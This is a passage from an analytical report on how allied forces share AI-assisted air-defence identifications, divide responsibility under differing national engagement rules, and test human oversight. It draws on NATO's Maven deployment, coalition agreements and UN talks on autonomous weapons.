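| Track identities | Allies copy a wrong label or show one aircraft twice | Original track number, sensor, who or what chose the label |
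| Equipment faults | An ally treats a missing reply as evidence | What failed, when, and which tracks it affects |
| AI-made products | Staff take a model's guess for an observation | Data and model version, meaning of the confidence score, whether a person checked it |

The timing of a code change matters as much as the codes themselves. Suppose a coalition in the Gulf changes its IFF codes at midnight GMT, but one battery loads the new ones at midnight local time, three hours earlier. For those three hours, no allied aircraft will answer that battery correctly, even though every transponder works.

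Fault reports are probably the hardest of these to obtain. A message that a radar has been blind to the north since 6 p.m. would help an ally, but it would help an enemy even more. A country can limit the risk by reporting the effect of a fault without its cause, for example with the message "do not rely on our IFF results until further notice".

Sharing AI-made products is a newer difficulty. Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI* describes a NATO warning that allies need to know how other members train their models, how to attribute the results, and what level of confidence is acceptable for each purpose. One country might use "high confidence" to mean that its model is right nine times in ten, and another to mean seven times in ten, but their reports would look the same on a shared map.

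Common formats solve part of this problem. In March 2026 the United States and Britain agreed on common data standards for systems that counter drones, according to NatSecPulse's *Defense Tech Signal Friday* (2026). But even when two systems exchange a label perfectly, the people who receive it may not know where it came from.

### How one wrong label becomes three

In this invented case, Country A's radar picks up an allied jet flying home, and A's software labels it a missile. A sends the track to Country B. B's radar has also detected the object, but B's software has not identified it, so when the software correctly merges the two tracks, it adopts A's label. It then transmits the merged track under a new number as a report from B.

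Country C, which has no radar in the area, receives both reports. C's format has no field for the original source, so the conversion drops it. A language model at C's headquarters then drafts a summary stating that two allies have identified a missile. C shares the summary with everyone, including A, where an officer who had doubted the label now reads that two other countries agree with it.

B's radar did confirm that something was there. But only A's software ever judged what it was.

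Counting copied labels as independent can make an officer far too confident. In the earlier example of 95 friendly and 5 hostile tracks and software that is 98 per cent accurate, a track with one "hostile" label has a 72 per cent chance of being hostile. Two independent labels would raise that to about 99.2 per cent, and three to 99.98 per cent. If the second and third labels are copies of the first, the chance stays at 72 per cent. An officer who took all three as independent would put the risk of hitting a friend at about 1 in 6,000, when it is more than 1 in 4.

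Correcting the mistake is harder than spreading it. If A's software relabels the jet as friendly after 20 seconds, the correction refers to A's track number. B's copy has a different number, so it may stay labeled hostile. C's summary is ordinary text, so correcting it takes a second message, which some of its readers will not see.

Each identification therefore needs an origin number that stays with it through every merger, conversion and summary. A display could then show "three reports, one origin", and operators could correct every copy of a mistaken identification. Because countries may object to exposing secret sensors, the number can be random and change daily, so that it shows only whether two reports share an origin. Reports with different origins are still not fully independent if the countries that produced them use the same classification software.

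NATO plans to use AI at the step where B merged the tracks. Grosswald's *NATO ACCS Air Defence Network* reports that the next phase of the alliance's air command system includes tools to help match tracks and combine sensor data, which people previously did by hand under time pressure. Better matching should reduce duplicate symbols, but it could also spread a wrong label to more screens unless the software keeps evidence for an object's position separate from evidence for its identity.

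### CSET's four uses for coalition software

CSET's *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026, examines whether decision-support software can help allies work together. Two of its three authors, Probasco and Kahn, also wrote the comparison of Patriot and AEGIS. The paper uses Maven as its main example and finds advantages in four tasks, but concludes that the primary obstacles are political or bureaucratic.

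Building a common operating picture is the most familiar of the four. Allies have long had incompatible networks, and software that brings their data together can produce a shared picture more quickly and reliably than staff can by hand. The invented case of the returning jet shows why designers should measure reliability separately from speed. A system could send A's mistake to twelve headquarters in two seconds, and all of them would then share the same wrong picture.

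The study describes coalition targeting staff who track national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets". A complete list for 20 countries, 30 types of target and 5 kinds of weapon would have 3,000 entries, and governments can change any of them overnight. Software can look up the right entry for every proposed strike, but only if someone has entered the latest changes.

NATO's version of Maven already enforces some limits of this kind. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the programme's AI chief, describes one in *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, published by AFCEA, a military communications association. If a country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", Lubecke can attach a tag that keeps it out of targeting work, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore".

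That is much safer than relying on everyone to remember a caveat, but the tag can cause a different mistake. If the image shows an allied patrol beside the proposed target, keeping the image out of the targeting process removes the evidence that should stop the strike. A better rule would forbid staff to use the image as grounds for an attack but still let it trigger a warning. The tag also has to pass to anything derived from the image, such as a paragraph that a language model writes about it.

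The study's third use is foreign disclosure, which means deciding which secrets a country may release to which allies. The guidance is complex, and software can help staff apply it faster. Delay can be as dangerous as a leak, because a flight plan cleared for release two hours after the aircraft lands is too late to protect anyone. But software trained on past decisions could repeat their excess caution. A headquarters should therefore count wrongly withheld warnings as well as wrongly released secrets, much as crew drills score both kinds of error.

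Fourth, software can now translate between allies in real time. Language barriers have at their worst contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field, according to the study. But the most important words in air defence are easy to confuse. If a translation tool renders "cease fire" and "hold fire" with the same phrase, a crew may let a missile continue towards an allied jet. Allies should agree on fixed translations for the few orders that start or stop an attack, and the receiving crew should repeat those orders back. A general translation model can handle other messages.

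The study first recommends that American and international policymakers build and calibrate confidence in these systems. Calibrating confidence is harder than building it. An alliance could build confidence with successful demonstrations, but to calibrate it, staff also need to see the system fail and know how often it does.

CSET's emphasis on politics and bureaucracy is persuasive for disclosure and caveats, where governments make the rules that the software must follow. It is less persuasive for identification. *Gettysburg*'s data link and IFF equipment malfunctioned, and no government was withholding data.

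### NATO's rapid adoption of Maven

NATO signed its contract with Palantir in March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, DefenseScoop reported. CSET reports that NATO Maven then gained initial security accreditation (the official approval to handle classified data) in six months and full approval in a year, while the process can take 18 months on American networks. This suggests that contracting and accreditation can be quick when commanders want a system, but comparing one fast case with a slow one does not show that NATO is usually quicker.

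NATO's Maven Smart System reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO can now use it on its classified network for exercises and missions. The system can run models from different companies, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta.

In March the software was in use at NATO's supreme headquarters and the joint command in Brunssum, and was due to reach the joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, that spring, according to Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*. The Italian-based corps that leads NATO's Allied Reaction Force reported that its staff had finished a Maven course in January (NRDC-ITA, 2026). Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* reports that about 550 people used the system at the Joint Warfare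 Centre. By late November, everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, could use it, and all 32 member countries had access, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*.

AFCEA puts the number of users at more than 10,000, but this counts people with access or accounts, many of whom may rarely open the software. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the programme, told Forces News that generals and admirals support it but that a "frozen middle" of officers would rather stick with PowerPoint. Some of that reluctance may be habit, and some may be reasonable caution about a system whose error rates the staff have not seen. A force can distinguish the two by testing whether the reluctant officers reject good advice as well as bad.

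Security accreditation does not settle that question, because it concerns whether a system protects its data, and a well-protected system can still label an ally's convoy as hostile. NATO's announcements report the system's approvals, features and exercises, but not how often it makes wrong identifications. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander at Norfolk, was more guarded. He told Rozouvan, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," and said staff needed to be careful about how they put data in and took it out.

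These questions will matter more as the software moves closer to weapons. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, David describes connecting a multinational chain from sensors to weapons, with 15 systems linked in less than a year. Lubecke wants machines to exchange data directly, with people stepping in only when they have to. In the invented case, an officer's doubt was the last chance to stop the copied label. A direct link from A's radar to B's missile battery would remove that chance unless the link blocked labels that rested on a single origin.

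### Secrets that allies keep from one another

The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* explains that NATO has five levels of classification and some 2,000 standards. Members also have their own secrecy rules, so a single map cannot show everyone the same things. A French officer and an American officer may, for good reasons, see different symbols for the same valley on the same system.

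Labels attached to the data make these differences manageable. Rozouvan writes in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO Maven complies with standards 4774 and 4778. These standards set out how to write a confidentiality label and bind it to data, so that the label travels with the data between systems.

Hidden symbols still leave a safety problem, because an empty area on the map can mean that nobody is there or that the viewer isn't allowed to know who is. A country can protect its special forces, for example, without revealing them by marking a larger area, say 20 by 20 km, in which nobody may fire without calling a named officer. It should also mark some areas where it has no forces, or an enemy who obtains the map will know where to look. Each area needs an expiry time, since crews will start ignoring the restrictions if too many outdated ones remain.

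Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, which are outside NATO, are frustrated that Europeans share too little information with them, according to Intelligence Online's *Les partenaires asiatiques de l'OTAN doutent de l'utilité du format IP4* (2026). *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO* (2026), an August article by the researchers behind the CSET study, urges these countries to learn from NATO's fast adoption of AI. But the four have no equivalent of NATO's joint command or its classified network, so buying the same software would not give them the same access to each other's data.

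### Dependence on American suppliers

Not every ally wants the same software. Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) report in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* that European defence ministries want to rely less on Palantir and on American technology generally. AFCEA notes that the Dutch parliament has called for an alternative within two years. France tested its own system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in Poland in June. Euronews (2026) lists Mistral AI, Safran, Thales and Airbus among the French firms that helped build it.

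Poland, which hosted that exercise, instead signed a national contract for Maven in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* say Europe has no exact equivalent with Palantir's scale and operational experience, which helps explain the choice.

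NATO officials consider some of these worries mistaken. David says the alliance owns its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls software updates, and a Palantir representative told AFCEA much the same. Both have an interest in defending the programme, but if they are right, an American government could not simply switch the system off or read its contents. NATO would still depend on Palantir's engineers to fix faults and adapt the software to new threats, so an ally might be unable to correct a labelling error by itself.

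CSET reports that the US government's treatment of Anthropic has made allies more anxious about this. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. In May, the Pentagon expanded its classified AI work with eight other companies and left Anthropic out, according to CSET's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). A force that had built its procedures around one company's model could lose that model because of a dispute it had no part in.

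The government's reasoning may worry allies even more than the exclusion does. The government defended the designation by arguing that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A European government could say the same of any American company whose software it uses, and with more reason, since it has less power over that company than Washington does.

NATO Maven can run several models, which reduces this risk because staff can replace one that becomes unavailable. But Drinkall's simulations showed that models differ considerably in the targets they choose, so staff would have to test the replacement before relying on it. A force that keeps a second model installed and tested can switch in hours instead of starting the installation and testing during a war.

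Policy is also diverging. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, writes that Europeans had assumed American AI-enabled weapons would follow principles shared by NATO members, but that Washington now puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints. ICDS wants Europeans to be able to use military AI without the United States. CSET warns that national systems may complicate allied operations. Both can be right, because a second supplier protects a country against losing the first but gives the allies another set of labels and formats to reconcile.

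Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* warns that if allies form regional intelligence groups because they doubt American reliability, the United States could gradually lose its place in networks it has long relied on. For air defence, the immediate effect would be more gaps in every ally's air picture.

### One shared system or several linked ones

If allies use one system, they all see the same labels, learn the same controls and receive corrections at the same time. But a software error also affects all of them, and no ally has a different result that might prompt someone to question it. With linked national systems, allies can catch errors in one another's systems, but they can also see conflicting pictures of the same airspace.

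Two allies with a battery each could share one system or use one each. Suppose there are 950 friendly and 50 hostile tracks, and each system has the same error rates as before. The case for adding a second system then depends on whose label permits a shot, a rule that has little to do with software.

| Arrangement | Friends exposed to fire | Hostiles that neither battery may attack |
|---|---|---|
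| One shared system | 19 | 1 |
| Two systems, each battery fires on its own label | About 38 | Almost none |
| Two systems, which must agree before either battery fires | Fewer than 1 | 2 |

Using two systems without an agreement rule is the most dangerous option for friendly aircraft, because a mistake by either system can bring one down. Adding an agreement rule makes it by far the safest option for them, but lets one more hostile through. The systems would disagree on about 39 tracks. If each disagreement takes a 20-second call to the other ally, resolving them all takes about 13 minutes. That is manageable over an evening but impossible during a mass missile attack.

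The figures assume that the two systems make their mistakes independently. If half of each system's errors come from a common cause, such as a shared radar feed or a missing flight plan, the agreement rule exposes about 10 friends instead of fewer than 1. Two national installations of Maven fed by the same sensors may therefore offer less protection than two independent systems would. France's Arcadia could be a more useful check on NATO Maven than a second copy of Maven, but only if it also draws on different data.

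Linking systems introduces new errors. Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official quoted in The Strategist, suggests that AI could eventually translate between national standards, so that allies spend less on making every system conform. This would help countries that cannot afford to replace their equipment. But a translation that turns "unknown" into "suspect" adds an error that was in neither national system. Allies should keep the original label beside the translated one, and use fixed rules rather than a language model to translate the few categories that can lead to weapons fire.

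Allies would probably do best to share a way of moving and labelling data, with at least two separate means of identification. NATO has made more progress on sharing data than on separate identification. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* warned in 2020 that the cost of developing AI would make it hard for members to share the burden. Many smaller allies cannot build a rival to Maven, but a second means of identification doesn't require one. A simple program that compares each "missile" label with the object's measured speed and the allies' flight schedules could run on an ordinary computer.

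## Settling whose rules apply when allies share a system

Allies who see the same track and agree on what it is may still disagree about whether to fire at it. Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that AI leaves them less time to settle such disagreements. Consultation is slow because allies have different interests, and each fears that the others will abandon it or drag it into an unwanted war. Before the Suez crisis of 1956 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, allies had months to argue and still did not agree. Lin-Greenberg imagines software predicting that a rival is about to move its mobile missile launchers out of their bases. The launchers would soon be hard to find, so leaders who disagreed about how to respond would have little time for debate.

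The argument is theoretical, and it applies better to some decisions than to others. The Patriot crews of 2003 had no time to consult another government, and their software was conventional. AI makes more difference in a headquarters, where allied officers once had hours to object to a target, but software can now help propose hundreds a day. In both settings, allies who cannot consult during an engagement must agree on the rules beforehand. Lin-Greenberg expects the problems to be worse for ad hoc coalitions, which often lack the institutions of a treaty alliance such as NATO.

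### Common machines without common authority

Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has standardised its machines so that they can exchange data and work as one, but has not settled whose rule governs them when two countries would treat the same target differently. NATO's targeting doctrine relies on a series of decisions by commanders, and automatic engagement is meant to be faster than those decisions. A shot that one member's rules allow can therefore commit the whole coalition, including members whose rules forbid it.

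Oktenli concedes that this is not yet a crisis. The article's main battlefield example is the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, in which several machines with different degrees of autonomy each carried out part of an attack. Oktenli has to imagine the same attack inside a coalition with conflicting rules. The article also overstates NATO's technical success, since allied systems can still give one aircraft two different labels. But NATO is moving in the direction that worries Oktenli. Its Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future forces, is working on a project to join national targeting systems so that NATO can "sense, decide and act at machine speed".

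### One drone and three allies

Suppose three allies defend a base together. Ally A requires a person to approve each engagement. Ally B lets its launcher fire automatically inside an agreed zone. Ally C lets a crew fire at an approaching drone without asking anyone, because it treats the shot as self-defence. A's radar detects a drone, B's launcher is the only one that can hit it, and an officer from C commands the base.

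The drone flies at 50 metres per second. The radar detects it 9 km from the base, and the launcher must fire before it comes within 3 km, which gives the allies 120 seconds. Their computers use 20 of those seconds. A's duty officer needs 60 seconds to approve a shot, because the officer first asks other units whether the drone is theirs. A crew following C's rule needs 10 seconds to judge that a drone is attacking and fire at it. In automatic mode, the launcher needs 2 seconds per drone. These times are invented.

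Every rule leaves enough time to deal with a single drone. If ten arrive together, A's officer can approve only one in the remaining 100 seconds. A crew using C's rule has just enough time to deal with all ten, while the automatic launcher needs only 20 seconds. The extra time A's officer takes is useful because the drone may belong to an ally, as the American Reaper did when a German warship targeted it in 2024.

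If the shot turns out to be a mistake, one government should have to investigate it, explain it and compensate the victims. Oktenli names three candidates: the country whose weapon fired (B in this example), the country whose sensors supplied the data (A), and the commander who set the rule on the network (from C). Each ally could plausibly argue that the other two are responsible.

Under the strictest rule, B's launcher cannot fire until A's officer approves. A is responsible for a wrong shot, since its officer had both the time and the duty to check. It is less clear who is responsible if the other nine drones hit the base, because A's caution caused the delay but the soldiers killed may be from B and C. The allies also need to know whether A requires approval from one of its own officers or would accept it from any qualified person. If any qualified person can approve, C's commander could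 authorize the shots, perhaps all ten at once.

Applying the launcher owner's rule causes no delay and makes responsibility easiest to assign, because B chose the weapon and trained the crew. But A's radar would then trigger automatic shots that A's own forces are not allowed to take. A could respond by marking its tracks "not for automatic fire", much as NATO members can mark images "not for targeting". B's launcher would then have no data to fire on automatically, so B's permissive rule would provide no protection.

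Under the commander's rule, the whole base follows C's policy and C answers for choosing it. B's crew would be firing according to C's idea of self-defence while still subject to B's laws, and governments attach national caveats to their forces partly to avoid such situations. Oktenli objects instead that autonomous systems act faster than a commander can decide. This is true of decisions made during an attack, but a commander can choose the rule the evening before, as the commander who is Oktenli's third candidate for responsibility did.

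The allies could also divide the sky, with A's rule applying north of a line and B's rule south of it. Each ally would be responsible for shots at targets in its own zone. This works best when each ally has its own radar and launcher, which is not the case here. Handing over a track at the line also takes time. If it takes 15 seconds, the drone travels 750 metres during the handover, and a jet at 250 metres per second travels 3.75 km. The zones need a buffer at least that wide, where one ally keeps control of the track until the other has accepted it.

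Under a self-defence exception, the strict rule applies for as long as waiting is safe. For example, B's crew could wait up to 80 seconds for A's officer, then let the launcher fire at anything still heading for the base. By then the officer would have approved one drone, and the launcher would need 18 of the last 20 seconds for the other nine. B is responsible for those nine shots because its crew decided that the exception applied.

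A self-defence exception could end up covering every shot. US Central Command accepted perceived self-defence as the reason for shooting down a British Tornado in 2003, although the jet was coming in to land. An object's flight path towards the base should therefore not be enough to trigger the exception. The conditions should also include its measured speed and a check against the routes that friendly aircraft use.

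| Solution | Who answers for a wrong shot | Drones engaged out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule | A | 1 |
| Launcher owner's rule | B | 10, if A lets B use its tracks |
| Commander's rule | C | 10, with no time to spare |
| Separate zones | Owner of the zone | 1 in A's zone, 10 in B's |
| Self-defence exception | A for the shot its officer approves, B for the rest | 10, nine of them in the last 20 seconds |

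The last column counts every drone as hostile. If one of the ten is an ally's drone returning home, it would probably be destroyed under the exception, since A's officer has time to ask about only one or two. The officer could make better use of the same 60 seconds by asking all units at once whether they have drones in the area. If none do, and A accepts group approval, the officer can approve all ten shots together, which would achieve more than changing the rule.

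For a slow drone, group approval under A's rule is probably best, with a narrow self-defence exception if the officer does not reply. The exception would have to take effect much earlier for a fast missile, and A should know that before it connects its radar.

### Limits that a machine can read

Oktenli proposes that each country declare its limits in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. Software could then compare the limits, so no lawyer would have to interpret a document during an attack. The system would apply the most restrictive limit by default and log which limit it used when it acted. Allies would also rehearse disagreements over these limits in their exercises.

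The three allies at the base might declare the following.

| Limit | A | B | C | Shared default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person, for each shot | None needed inside the zone | The crew, in self-defence | A person, for each shot |
| Distance from the base | Up to 20 km | Up to 8 km | Up to 10 km | Up to 8 km |
| Targets | Drones | Drones and missiles | Anything attacking | Attacking drones |
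| Permission expires | Midnight | 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. | 10 p.m. |

The shared default is stricter than any one country's rules because it takes the tightest limit from each row. For example, B and C could each fire at an attacking missile 5 km away under their own rules, but the coalition could not.

This problem grows with the number of members. If each country allowed 90 per cent of the shots a commander wanted, and their limits were unrelated, three countries together would allow about 73 per cent, and all 32 NATO members about 3 per cent. Real limits overlap, so the drop would be smaller, but the default should still apply only the limits of the countries that supply the track, the weapon, the commander or the territory for a particular shot.

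The log would help investigators tell whether a rule was bad or had been entered wrongly. They could see, for instance, that the system had correctly applied A's 20 km limit, or that a clerk had typed 200. But if C's staff entered A's limit wrongly and B's launcher fired, the log would not settle whether C is responsible. The allies would still need an agreement on that.

### Mass attacks, secret limits and rules that resist encoding

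In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Hart, a retired air vice-marshal, expects a war against an equal opponent to overwhelm NATO's targeting staff. Hart wants commanders to delegate authority in advance and push decisions down to units at the front. A strict default has the opposite effect, and at the imaginary base it would leave nine of the ten drones untouched.

The two proposals are compatible if each country declares one set of limits for normal conditions and another for a mass attack. A might accept group approval once more than three drones arrive within a minute. If A refuses to relax its limits, the commander finds out before the attack and can connect B's launcher to another country's radar. The allies should avoid a default that someone switches off during an attack because nobody had planned for it.

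Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a government may not want even its allies to know when it would hold its fire. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* warns that visible differences between national rules show an adversary where an alliance hesitates, and that China and Russia already probe for such gaps. A shared default removes some of these differences by making neighbouring batteries behave alike. But an adversary could then pressure the strictest member, knowing that member's limits restrict the other allies too.

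Each country could keep its limits on its own computer, which would return only "yes", "no" or "ask" when the shared system proposed a shot. That would hide the full set of limits from allies but not necessarily from an enemy. Suppose the coalition holds its fire beyond some distance between 0 and 64 km. An enemy can send drones to different distances and see which ones draw fire. If the coalition always follows its rule, six flights are enough to find the limit to within a kilometre, because each flight halves the remaining range. The allies can make that knowledge less useful by changing the limits often, but their own crews then have more to keep track of.

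Some rules are also hard to encode. Software can compare distances, times and target types, but it cannot reliably decide whether a pilot has hostile intent. No single value could represent the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" either. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States insists that the right level varies with the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon.

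A country can still encode its decision for one weapon in one place. For example, the United States could declare that a certain launcher may fire automatically at drones within 8 km of a certain base until 6 a.m. Where a rule depends on intent or proportionality, the entry should be "ask", followed by the name of a duty officer and how long the crew must wait for an answer. If most entries are "ask", the allies are not ready to share an automatic weapon.

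The system must also verify that a change to the limits is genuine. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* warns that adversaries could imitate a commander's voice or image to issue false orders, and that multinational forces may be especially vulnerable because their staff do not know one another's procedures well. In 2019, criminals used a cloned voice to trick an employee of a British energy firm into transferring hundreds of thousands of dollars. If someone forged a message that A had relaxed its rule, B's launcher could fire without A's consent. Requiring a digital signature and a return call to a known number would make such deception much harder.

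### What NATO, the Political Declaration and the UN talks settle

NATO has six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They give A good grounds to demand a log and a way to stop the launcher. They do not settle whether A's rule or B's applies to the drone because, as Oktenli points out, they do not set thresholds. SETA's *NATO in the Technopolar World* (2026) describes a shift from a mainly normative AI strategy in 2021 to a more operational one in 2024, with more attention to testing. Testing can show whether a launcher complies with A's limit, but the allies still have to decide whether that limit should apply.

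The Political Declaration that the United States launched at The Hague in 2023 does not settle whose rules apply when allies share a system. It covers all military uses of AI, not just weapons, but Breaking Defense (2023) describes it as a set of non-binding best practices and principles based on Pentagon policies. Two countries can follow all of them and still have different rules about automatic fire.

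The UN talks are more specific about weapons. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee adopted a resolution that listed "miscalculations" among the risks of autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the vote as 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The detailed drafting takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus.

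GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the convention's expert group, sets out many of the terms. It would have countries operate autonomous weapons under a "responsible chain of command and control" and limit their targets, area, duration and number of engagements. Software can compare all four limits. The draft also provides for timely deactivation and for internal investigations of incidents that may have broken the laws of war. Responsibility stays with states and individuals and cannot pass to a machine, so none of the three allies could blame the launcher.

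But the draft does not cover systems that several countries share, nor does it divide responsibility among those countries. A coalition unit usually has two chains of command, one to the coalition's commander and one to its own government. If B's crew receives conflicting orders from the two, a requirement for a responsible chain of command does not settle which order the crew should follow.

The group's 2026 draft kept the main elements. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged countries to preserve the draft's paragraph on human judgment and control, which includes oversight by a responsible chain of command. The ICRC (2026) highlighted a paragraph requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Oktenli's log would be one way to make a shared system traceable.

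Before the group adopted its final report by consensus in September, its chair explained how to read the definition of an autonomous weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished between a specific formation that officers have picked out and a whole class of targets. A weapon can still count as autonomous if officers choose only the class and the system picks the objects within it. B's launcher would therefore probably fall within the definition, even though B's officers chose the zone and limited the targets to drones.

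The same transcript shows how differently NATO members can read an agreed text. Turkey said references to human judgment and control created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control. It also said weapons could still perform functions a person had authorised earlier, including self-protection. Turkey took "must" to refer only to each country's existing obligations. It has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires legal reviews of new weapons, so even an agreed duty to review a shared launcher could mean different things to different allies.

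On 21 November 2026, the convention's members gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They will decide whether it should be legally binding only after it is drafted. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Vestner and Cleobury's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the UN has also gained a new forum on military AI in general. Allies who want to share a launcher in 2027 cannot wait for either process to settle whose rule applies.

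### American, British, German and French positions

The United States favours voluntary norms and argues that the existing laws of war already require human judgment where it matters. At the UN talks in March 2026, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute. As an example, the institute says a counter-drone system under heavy threat may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area before striking) used in a city. By that reasoning, American policy could allow B's automatic zone.

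Germany's written position looks much stricter. Oktenli cites Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, which rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to work for an international ban. But the government that signed it left office in 2025, so the agreement is weak evidence of German policy in late 2026. Its wording could also permit B's launcher if a crew supervises the launcher and can stop it.

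Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted some autonomy under human command. A zone in which weapons operate automatically under human supervision might satisfy both positions.

The four countries may therefore differ less over a particular drone than their public language suggests, or they may differ more, since their crews' rules of engagement are usually secret. A coalition planner should ask each government what it would allow this launcher to do at this base rather than infer the answer from a policy paper.

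The split within NATO goes beyond these four. JURIST lists Belgium among seven countries that led the push for a binding protocol, while Turkey told the expert group that its work should not lead to one.

Public opinion can also limit governments, especially those that host another country's weapons. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey in which 72 per cent of Germans and 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. The survey predates the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and opinions may have changed. But Germany and South Korea both host large American forces, and either government might object to automatic fire from its territory even when the launcher and crew are American.

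### What a coalition agreement should contain

Before A connects its radar to B's launcher, the three allies and the host country should agree in writing on the following points.

- Whose limits count for each shot, and what happens if a country has not declared any. The safest default is that its data and weapons cannot take part in automatic fire.
- Who may approve a shot for another country, whether that person may approve a group of targets, and how long a crew must wait for an answer.
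- Whom self-defence covers. One country may include only its own unit, while another includes every ally on the base. The agreement should also list the measurements that a crew needs before using the exception.
- What counts as a mass attack, who declares it, which limits change and when they change back.
- Who can stop a shot. Every ally with aircraft or drones in the area should have a direct line to the launcher's crew.
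- How a country changes its limits or withdraws its data. Each change needs a signature, a return call, an expiry time and an acknowledgement from every unit it affects.
- Which government answers first for a wrong shot, a shot that came too late and a wrongly entered limit. The victims' families should be able to go to one government, and the allies can divide the cost among themselves later.
- What the log contains and who may read it. A country that loses people should receive the relevant entries within days, even if the full investigation takes a year.
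- What the allies will tell the adversary and the public after a mistake, including which of them did not authorise the shot.

Governments will probably resist the last three points most, because they involve admitting fault or showing that the coalition is divided. But if the allies leave these points out, they will have to negotiate them after someone has died, when each government has the strongest reason to blame another.

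## Testing and exercising oversight before and during operations

An agreement on who can stop a shot is useful only if the order reaches the launcher in time, which allies can find out only by testing it. They also need to test whether fixes work. After the 2003 shootdowns, the US Army revised Patriot's software and tested the new version with a specially trained unit. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reported that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent" in the test.

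The crews had also completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and organisers rewrote parts of the test to work around this, so nobody could tell how much of a bad result came from the software and how much from the crew. Hawley borrows the term "hollow test" for an event that meets the requirement to hold a test, though people learn little about the system from it. To avoid a hollow test, crews should have to pass a skills check before the test begins.

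### From the laboratory to the theatre of operations

Testing should start in a laboratory, where testers know the true identity of every track. They run the software alone, then with single operators, and count errors separately for each situation, such as slow jets that do not answer IFF. The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, DoD (2024), requires some test data to be kept from developers, who could otherwise tune the software to pass the test.

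Next, whole crews use the software in a simulator, with allied controllers on the radio. A simulator can run hundreds of attacks cheaply, but crews must not be able to guess what is coming. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, describes an American audit of AEGIS tests from the 1980s. In those tests, threats came from a predictable area, and crews could tell that an attack was about to start when aircraft left the range.

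Multinational exercises add real aircraft, radios, IFF codes and secrecy rules. They include too few attacks to measure how often a rare error happens, but they can expose problems that the simulator's designers assumed would not occur, such as a wrong code or a missing telephone number. Real jets can fly home while a computer simulates incoming missiles, so crews can practise the most dangerous situation without anyone firing.

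The last checks take place in the theatre of operations, with the people who will fight and the equipment they will use. A friendly aircraft can fly the return route with its transponder on and then off, while the launchers are locked. Allies can also run and time a cease-fire drill every day. Simulated tracks can be dangerous on a live system, so they need a permanent mark and a separate training mode. Ding recounts that in 1979, training data and a brief circuit failure produced a false warning of a Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate.

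### Scenarios taken from past losses

Past losses suggest six scenarios that every coalition should test.

| Scenario | What testers do | What the crews should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| IFF lost | Make the set show old replies, without a warning | Notice the fault, tell allies and stop treating silence as evidence |
| Data link lost | Freeze all allied tracks for ten minutes | Notice that the tracks are old and call the allied controller |
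| Watch change | Bring in a new crew during a fault | List every fault before taking over |
| Friends returning during an attack | Send two jets home among incoming missiles, one of them late and off its route | Engage the missiles and spare both jets |
| Conflicting national rules | Have one ally withdraw permission for automatic fire halfway through | Stop automatic fire that relies on that ally's data |
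| Cease-fire | Have a pilot report being fired on while one launcher is off the main radio network | Get an acknowledgement from every launcher in time |

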